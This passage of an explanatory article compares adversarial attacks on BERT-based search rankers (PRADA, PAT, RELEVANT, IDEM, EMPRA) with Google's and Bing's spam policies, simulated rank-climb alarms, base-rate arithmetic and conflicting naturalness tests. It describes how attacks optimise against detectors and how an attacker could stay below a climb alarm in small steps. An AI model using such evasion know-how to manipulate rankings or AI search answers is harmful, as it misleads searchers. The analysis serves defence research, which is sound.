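Google's spam policies don't apply to a small hotel's page that describes its rooms in bad English, if the hotel wrote the description for its guests and hasn't bought any links. An annotator in one of the attack studies might well mark the same page as attacked.

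The quality of the writing does matter to spam review in a few places. Google's example of keyword stuffing is a 58-word paragraph that mentions app store credit five times. The problem is the repetition, as the grammar is fine apart from one odd phrase ("mess up with users"). Google's form for reporting spam describes a stuffed page as one that "looks unnatural and hard to read". Google's examples of scaled content abuse also include pages that contain search keywords but make little or no sense to a reader. Brittle-BERT's fragments would fit that description if a site owner put them on many pages.

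Bad writing may also lower a page's rank without counting as spam. Duane Forrester of Bing suggested in an old blog post, reported by Search Engine Land, that typos and poor grammar affect how Bing ranks pages.

Google's policies mention synonym swaps twice, both times in connection with copying. One rule covers people who take text from another site, substitute synonyms and republish it, and the other covers people who do this to produce many pages. Neither rule covers PRADA's method of changing a few words on a single page if the owner wrote the original. If an intruder makes the change on somebody else's site, Google calls it hacked content and warns that hackers may alter existing pages subtly so that the owner won't notice. The same eight word swaps on the page about Japan's government could therefore fall under the rule on scraping, the rule on hacking or only the general definition,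 depending on who made them and where the text came from.

### Programs, reviewers and raters

Google detects spam mainly with automated systems that run constantly, including SpamBrain, which it describes as its AI-based spam-prevention system. It announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to these systems. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. A site that fixes its violations may recover once the systems detect, over a period of months, that it complies.

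Human reviewers can also penalise a site, which Google calls a manual action. Google then notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for site owners, and the owner can ask for another review (Google, 2024). Google uses human review only "as needed" and says such reviews are rare under its site reputation policy. Under that policy, reviewers consider whether the suspect pages match the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for the text, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere, with no single factor deciding the case.

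Search quality raters are a separate group of about 16,000 contract workers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. In a typical task described by Google, a rater compares two sets of results for the same query, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well the pages in each set match the query. The ratings don't directly change any page's position, but Rijo adds that Google uses them together to test and train its rankings, so they can affect a page indirectly.

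Like the annotators in the attack studies, raters read pages and follow written instructions, but they answer a different question. Google's guidelines for raters (Google, 2025) have a section on spammy pages, which covers expired domains, site reputation, scaled content, and main content made with little effort, originality or added value. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* that in October 2026 the company also explained to site owners how raters judge the quality of a page's main content. A rater who saw PRADA's version of the page on Japan would consider whether it helps the searcher. The phrase "Constitution monarchy" might lower the rating a little, but the rater would have no reason to ask whether a program had put it there.

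### Changes during 2026

Most of this year's changes concern conduct that a reader of the text could not see. Google's *Latest documentation updates* gives dates for several of them.

In April, Google announced that it may take manual action based on users' spam reports, so a visitor can now prompt a review. Previously, it had used the reports to improve its detection systems. Also in April, Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) prohibited sites from interfering with the browser's back button. Google has enforced this rule since 15 June, and a page can violate it regardless of its text.

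On 15 May, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search results. The edits GEO-Bench tested, which aim to move a product up a language model's list, would therefore count as spam if an owner used them to manipulate those answers.

According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under that policy have not affected search results in the European Economic Area since 30 August. Google may instead rank the affected part of the site separately from the rest. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* cites a Reuters report that the company hoped to settle an investigation by the European Commission. A page under such a manual action can now rank lower for a searcher in New York than for one in Paris.

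Pi Datametrics' *Google Algorithm Updates* also lists four Google spam updates this year, in March, June, August and September. The August update took less than three days to reach every country and language, according to Google's status page (2026). The September update took two weeks. An altered page that passes today may fail after the next update, even though its text hasn't changed.

### What an engine can see and an annotator can't

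An annotator gets one text, sometimes with a query, while a search engine can use all the data it has collected about the page, the site and its users. Outsiders don't know how much of this data Google or Bing uses to find altered text.

Earlier crawls are the most direct evidence, since comparing a page with its old copy reveals even a fluent edit. A search engine can also look for the same text on other sites. If a page differs from an older page on another site by only one word in twenty-five, its owner probably copied the text and swapped in synonyms, a practice Google's scraping rule describes.

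Google also generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. An altered document may therefore do better on a respected hospital's site than on a site full of copied articles. The studies of ranking attacks leave this out.

Parthasarathy's slides divide spammers' targets into a page's content and the links that point to it. Links can show that a page's owner paid for them, but they are hard for an annotator to judge because most of them are on other people's pages.

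After a page has risen in the rankings, clicks provide evidence of whether it answers the query. If IDEM's sentence brings a page about slings to the top for a question about carrying a baby on the back, many parents who open it will return to the results because it doesn't properly answer their question. *Bing On How It Ranks Web Pages & Content* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2020) reported that Bing named user engagement among its ranking factors, along with relevance, quality and credibility, freshness, location and loading time. Clicks are a weak signal for rare queries, though, because few people ever see the page.

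### A simulated alarm for sudden climbs

A successful attack also raises the page's rank, which the search engine can detect. Liu and colleagues simulated a response to this in the RELEVANT study. They used each attack to try to raise pages that ranked between 95th and 100th on average for a group of about 20 related queries. They then trained the ranker for four more rounds, each time treating documents that had climbed more than 20 places as abnormal and adding them to the training data as examples of irrelevant pages. PRADA, PAT and RELEVANT could adapt to the updated ranker, while the keyword-stuffed pages were not changed.

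The table shows the share of documents that rose for every query in their group, and the average number of places gained per query.

| Attack | Rose for every query, fixed ranker | Rose for every query, after four rounds | Places gained, fixed ranker | Places gained, after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 15.3% | 6.2% | 16.9 | 5.8 |
| RELEVANT, substitutions | 40.1% | 12.8% | 27.8 | 11.0 |
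| PAT | 27.5% | 9.8% | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| RELEVANT, inserted phrase | 48.6% | 19.8% | 36.7 | 17.4 |
| Query words put at the top | 33.9% | 9.3% | 32.6 | 7.2 |

Every attack lost more than half its effect by either measure, and the stuffed pages lost the most. On a second collection, ClueWeb09, PRADA's share fell from 46.0% to 21.5%. The response worked without testing how natural the text was. It also weakened PRADA, even though PRADA's documents climbed fewer than 20 places on average and many should therefore have escaped the alarm. The ranker had presumably learned something from the documents that did trigger the alarm.

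The simulation makes the engine's job easier than it is on the web. The abnormal documents were all attacked documents, so the researchers never had to separate an attack from an honest rise in rank. Real pages can also jump in the rankings when an owner rewrites them, a newspaper links to them, or competitors disappear. In another part of the same study, Liu and colleagues randomly deleted a tenth of the collection in each round, and PRADA's documents gained 26.9 places instead of 16.9. Unaltered pages would probably have gained places too. The paper reports how well the attacks worked after retraining, but not whether the ranker became worse at placing honest pages.

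An attacker who knew the limit could also stay below it. A page at rank 95 could reach the top ten in five steps of no more than 20 places each, waiting a round between steps. The attacker would need a way to keep each gain small, and each extra edit would leave another difference between crawls.

### One million pages

Suppose an engine checks one million pages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are altered. Its filter catches 90% of the altered pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags

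0.90 × 1,000 = 900 altered pages and 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 original ones.

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged pages, or 1.8%, are altered. If the engine demoted every flagged page, it would demote about 55 unaltered pages for each altered one. If a human reviewer checked them all instead, at three minutes each, the work would take more than a year full-time, and a real index holds far more than a million pages.

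For at least half of the flags to be correct, the filter could flag at most 900 original pages, a false-positive rate of 0.09%. The acceptability classifier that Chen and colleagues tested flagged 22% of originals, more than 200 times that rate.

The engine can raise its threshold, though it then misses more altered pages, or it can act only when several signals agree. The table gives invented figures for both approaches. The second signal, a sudden climb, flags 60% of altered pages and 1% of originals. The third, a suspicious pattern of links, flags 80% of altered pages and 2% of originals. The calculation assumes that the signals' errors are independent.

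| Rule | Altered pages flagged | Original pages flagged | Flagged pages that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Same filter, much stricter threshold | 400 | 999 | 29% |
| Text filter and sudden climb | 540 | 500 | 52% |
| Text filter, sudden climb and links | 432 | 10 | 98% |

A second signal helps much less if it tends to flag the same pages as the first. Suppose it were a grammar checker instead of a rank alarm. A high-perplexity page of leftover menus and part numbers would often fail the grammar check too. If the checker flagged a fifth of the original pages that the first filter had flagged, 9,990 original pages would remain, and only 5% of the pages flagged by both would be altered. An engine therefore gains more from evidence about links, crawls or clicks than from another test of the prose.

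A milder penalty also makes false alarms less harmful. Parthasarathy says Bing aims to neutralise the effect of spam techniques on the ranking. An engine that ignores a suspicious sentence when it scores the page does little harm if the sentence is legitimate, so it can use a looser threshold than an engine that removes the page.

### Missing figures and live tests

Google's spam policies contain no enforcement figures, such as the number of pages the company demotes for keyword stuffing or any other practice, the share of violations its systems miss, or the share of demotions that are mistakes. Without such figures, an outsider can't replace the invented rates above with real ones or estimate how often Google would catch a page altered by PRADA or IDEM.

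Wu et al., Chen et al. and Liu et al. tested their attacks on laboratory rankers with no spam review. Boucher et al. tested hidden characters on Google and Bing, but their success shows only that the engines indexed the disguised text, not that it passed a spam review.

RELEVANT first trains an imitation of the target ranker on the results the target returns for many queries, because a real engine reveals only its results. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries made without its permission, including queries that only check a page's rank. Unlike a researcher in the laboratory, an attacker who collects Google's results with unauthorized automated queries breaks the rules before changing a word of any document, and leaves a record in Google's logs.

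The imitation ranker might also be a poor guide to a commercial engine, which also uses signals that an edit to the text doesn't change. In the RELEVANT study, the imitation worked almost as well as direct access to the target, but both rankers were versions of BERT. The inserted phrase raised 48.6% of documents for every query in their group when chosen using the imitation, and 49.8% with direct access.

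## Why do the tests disagree?

Researchers outside search companies can only test the text itself, and those tests often give conflicting results for the same pages. In the RELEVANT study, Liu and colleagues tested nine kinds of text with the OSD spam detector, two grammar checkers and a human panel. The table gives OSD's results at the loosest and strictest of the four thresholds they used.

| Text | Flagged by OSD, threshold 0.08 | Flagged by OSD, threshold 0.02 | Grammarly errors | Accepted by people |
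|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | – | 56 | 89% |
| RELEVANT, inserted phrase | 6.4% | 38.3% | 63 | 82% |
| RELEVANT, substitutions | 4.5% | 25.6% | 73 | 75% |
| PAT | 8.0% | 46.2% | 65 | 73% |
| PRADA | 11.2% | 50.5% | 97 | 62% |
| RELEVANT, substitutions, no naturalness reward | 9.0% | 46.0% | 107 | 34% |
| RELEVANT, inserted phrase, no naturalness reward | 9.7% | 54.5% | 76 | 14% |
| Query words put at the top | 24.7% | 80.2% | 85 | 5% |
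| Query words written over part of the page | 67.6% | 97.1% | 111 | 4% |

At the loosest threshold, the spam detector OSD flags only 24.7% of the pages that open with query words, while people accept 5% of them as unattacked. When RELEVANT inserts a phrase without the naturalness reward, OSD flags 9.7% of the pages and people accept 14%. A researcher who ran only OSD could report that about 90% of these pages escape detection, although people rejected 86% of them.

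The detector and the people nevertheless put the eight attacks in almost the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's positions in the two orders. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. Compared with the human order, OSD at 0.08 reaches 0.90, Grammarly 0.79 and Chegg Writing 0.69. The tests therefore disagree less about which attacks look worse than about how many texts should pass.

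### Seven attacks, four automatic scores

Bigdeli and colleagues' EMPRA study allows a broader comparison because it reports four automatic scores and a human imperceptibility score for each of seven attacks. The paper does not report the correlations below, which are newly calculated from its published averages, and each is based on only seven or eight points. The last column uses the human scores from the 2026 panel, which probably judged the same texts.

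| Automatic score | 2024 panel, seven attacks | 2024 panel, with the originals added | 2026 panel, seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly quality | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Acceptability classifier | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Dale–Chall readability | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Grammarly's perfect match with the 2024 panel is partly luck. In the panel's ranking, each attack is only one to three judgements out of 64 ahead of the next, so a few different answers would have changed the order. The perplexity result is even weaker evidence, since a random order of seven attacks would reach a correlation of 0.57 or more about one time in ten. Most of the mismatch between perplexity and the panel comes from GPT-4's rewrites, which people liked best but which came fifth on perplexity. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.89.

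The original documents have the lowest perplexity, the best acceptability score and the second-best Grammarly score, yet the 2024 annotators gave them 0.50, the same as Query+. The 2026 annotators ranked the originals first, as one would expect from the automatic scores.

In the IDEM study by Chen and colleagues, Grammarly's ranking correlates with the human ranking at 0.81 across six attack settings. Query+ is the main exception. Its Grammarly quality score of 49 is not far below the original documents' 59 and well above PRADA's 22, but its human score is the lowest, at 0.36 compared with PRADA's 0.45.

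### Different properties

A query at the top of a passage is good English, so Grammarly flags few errors. But the IDEM study's annotators knew how ranking attacks work, so they could recognise one even when its grammar was correct.

Automatic tests can contradict one another in the same way. In their 2023 study of defences, Chen and colleagues set OSD's threshold to maximise accuracy on PRADA's training examples. OSD then flagged 0.8% of PRADA's passages, 3.9% of IDEM's and just under 1% of the originals. The acceptability classifier ranked the two attacks in the opposite order, flagging 83% of the same PRADA passages and 39% of IDEM's. OSD responds to repeated keywords, which are likely to appear in the sentences IDEM writes to link a page to a query, while the classifier responds to faulty English, which is common in PRADA's passages.

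Readability formulas measure difficulty rather than naturalness. The Dale–Chall score estimates the school grade a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. PRADA's passages scored 9.9 and the originals 9.8. Replacing "taking" with "took" leaves the sentence equally long and its words equally familiar, so the error barely changes the score. GPT-4's rewrites scored 11.0, the hardest to read by this measure, although both panels accepted them more often than those of any other attack.

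*SemAttack* (2022), an attack on text classifiers, reports edits that usually look good to people but can greatly change the scores that GPT-2 and BERT give. In its human check, people classified 50 altered and 50 untouched texts in each of two languages. They classified 93.9% of the altered English restaurant and shop reviews correctly, about two percentage points less than for the untouched reviews. That result measures whether a review still conveys its opinion, but a reader can easily tell that a reviewer hated the food and still think the review looks odd.

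### A few bad words among hundreds

Grammar counts and spam scores cover the whole page, but a person may reject a page because of one phrase. In the RELEVANT study, Grammarly counted more errors in PRADA's texts than in texts containing the five-word phrase written without the naturalness reward, yet people accepted over four times as many of PRADA's texts.

Position probably explains much of this gap. The five words appear together at the top, where people start reading, while PRADA's errors are scattered. Attackers have a reason to choose the top because the ranker also responds most strongly there. With its naturalness reward, RELEVANT's phrase raised 48.6% of documents for every query in their group when placed first, 27.5% when placed in the middle and 25.2% at the end. IDEM can put its sentence anywhere, but when Chen and colleagues used a good imitation of the target ranker to choose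 sentences, 84% of those added to passages from ranks 51–100 went at the very beginning. None of the automatic scores in these studies gives extra weight to the opening of a page.

### One text or two

Some tests judge the altered text alone, and others compare it with the original. For judging grammar, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends showing people both versions and asking whether the changes added mistakes. It notes that two earlier studies of altered text asked about grammar but did not clearly ask that question.

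In the passage on prenatal vitamins, GPT-4 rewrote every sentence, while PRADA changed six words. A test that scores only the new version will rate GPT-4's higher, and the acceptability classifier passed GPT-4's version and failed PRADA's. A program that compares the wording with the original will show that GPT-4 changed far more. Both results are correct, because the first test measures how natural the new text is and the second measures how much the wording changed.

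### Messy originals and movable thresholds

Every single-text test compares an altered page with some idea of normal text, and normal text differs from one collection to the next. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, perplexity could hardly separate planted passages from clean ones when they answered general questions. On FiQA, a collection about finance, the planted passages were more fluent than the clean texts, so a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. A filter for low perplexity would have penalised the most reliable genuine passages. *Attack-in-the-Chain* found that the GPT-2 perplexities of its altered documents and their originals largely overlapped, and concluded that a filter would either discard too many originals or let too many attacks through.

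Researchers have also used very different thresholds for OSD. Its designers' best setting was 0.65, the defence study used 0.36 on short passages, and the RELEVANT study used 0.08 to 0.02 on longer documents. Lowering the threshold within that last range raises the detection rate for RELEVANT's unrewarded phrase from 9.7% to 54.5%. Like the PRADA paper, the RELEVANT study gives no detection rate for the original documents, so readers can't tell whether 54.5% is a good result for the detector. Nimase and colleagues avoid this problem by first fixing the share of original documents that a filter may flag, then comparing attacks.

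### Attacks that aim at the test

Many attacks use a measure of naturalness while they are choosing their edits. RELEVANT trains its program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries edits and receives a numerical reward for each. An edit that fails to lift the page past a chosen competitor for every query in the group earns a fixed penalty. Otherwise the reward is

largest gain in relevance score + naturalness term.

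For inserted phrases, the naturalness term is 0.8 times a language-model score plus 0.1 times a next-sentence score, a model's estimate of how well one passage follows another. For substitutions, it is 0.1 times the semantic similarity between the altered page and the original. PRADA counts an attack as successful only if it meets a minimum similarity. IDEM and EMPRA choose which sentence to insert, and where, partly by a next-sentence score from BERT.

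A naturalness score is weaker evidence once an attack has used it to select sentences. Suppose a score equals a sentence's true naturalness plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker generates 500 sentences and keeps the highest scorer, its score will be about 4.3. On average, only half of that is naturalness, because selecting for high scores favors large positive errors as much as natural sentences. A second test with unrelated errors would give the same sentence about 2.15.

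Requiring a minimum score causes a similar problem. If a program discards every edit that scores below 0.9 for similarity, all its published texts will score at least 0.9, whatever people would think of them. PRADA's high similarity scores are therefore weak evidence that its edits preserve meaning.

Two scores may also share errors, even when they come from different models. Chen and colleagues chose IDEM's sentences with BERT and measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2. When they chose sentences by the next-sentence score alone, edited passages from ranks 51–100 had an average perplexity of 31.8, compared with 37.3 for the untouched passages. For passages from the bottom of the ranking, the averages were 43.6 and 50.5. An edited page can't resemble ordinary web text more closely than ordinary web text does, so the lower perplexity shows only that both models give good scores to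 bland, predictable sentences.

The best protection is a held-out test, one the attack was not optimised for. Liu and colleagues' attack, HydraText, directly minimises the number of changed words and maximises similarity. Because the rival attacks didn't optimise those two measures, the researchers added four others: the increase in LanguageTool errors, GPT-2 perplexity, and human ratings of naturalness and of whether the text kept its meaning. An attack on a classifier normally counts as successful if it changes the label and passes a similarity threshold. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* corrects this success rate by having people check the meaning of the altered sentences and estimating a "real" rate from their answers. The closer the two rates are, the less the attack has gained from flaws in the similarity score.

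By this standard, RELEVANT's evaluation is better than its reward might suggest. Liu and colleagues judged naturalness with OSD, the two grammar checkers and annotators, none of which the program had used in training. The inserted phrase scored better with both Grammarly and the annotators when the program had trained with the naturalness reward. Using similarity scores to build an attack can also improve human ratings. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* suggests that people rated TextFooler above GeneticAttack on preserved meaning because TextFooler used a sentence encoder to reject bad edits.

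When an attack is designed to do well on a score and still does poorly, that is strong evidence that its edits look unnatural. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, StealthRank's program favoured fluent text and avoided promotional words, but its edits raised the perplexity of product descriptions more than fourfold, and the benchmark's word list flagged over half of them. The list also flagged many of TAP's additions, although the model that wrote them had been told to avoid promotional words.

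A test held out from one attack can be built into a later one. In 2024, Liu and colleagues evaluated their attack, which combines edits of different sizes, with the now customary set of tests: OSD, Grammarly, GPT-2 perplexity and a human panel. A later attack could be optimized against the three automated tests. Bigdeli and colleagues describe one framework, apparently the same 2024 attack, that already uses GPT-4's assessment of fluency as a reward.

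The same circularity can inflate detectors' scores. In the defence study, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on about 144,000 passages altered by PRADA, PAT and IDEM. The classifiers did very well on new passages from attacks they had trained on, but poorly on passages from an unfamiliar attack. A high detection rate on familiar attacks may mean that the classifier has learned patterns specific to one program, such as the string of words PAT adds to the front of a passage.

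### The case for automatic scores

Automatic scores are still useful because they can cover many more passages than human judges can. Bigdeli and colleagues measured perplexity and readability on 10,000 passages per attack but collected human judgements on only 32. A program can also repeat the measurement after every change to an attack.

Automatic scores are repeatable if the software doesn't change. GPT-2 gives a passage the same perplexity every time, whereas the two EMPRA panels gave Brittle-BERT's texts very different scores.

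Programs can even detect crude attacks better than people can. The 2024 annotators accepted almost half of Brittle-BERT's passages, but the acceptability classifier flagged 94% of them. Researchers could use this filter to rule out the worst attacks first and save the annotators' time for fluent insertions and rewrites, which the classifier can hardly distinguish from ordinary pages.
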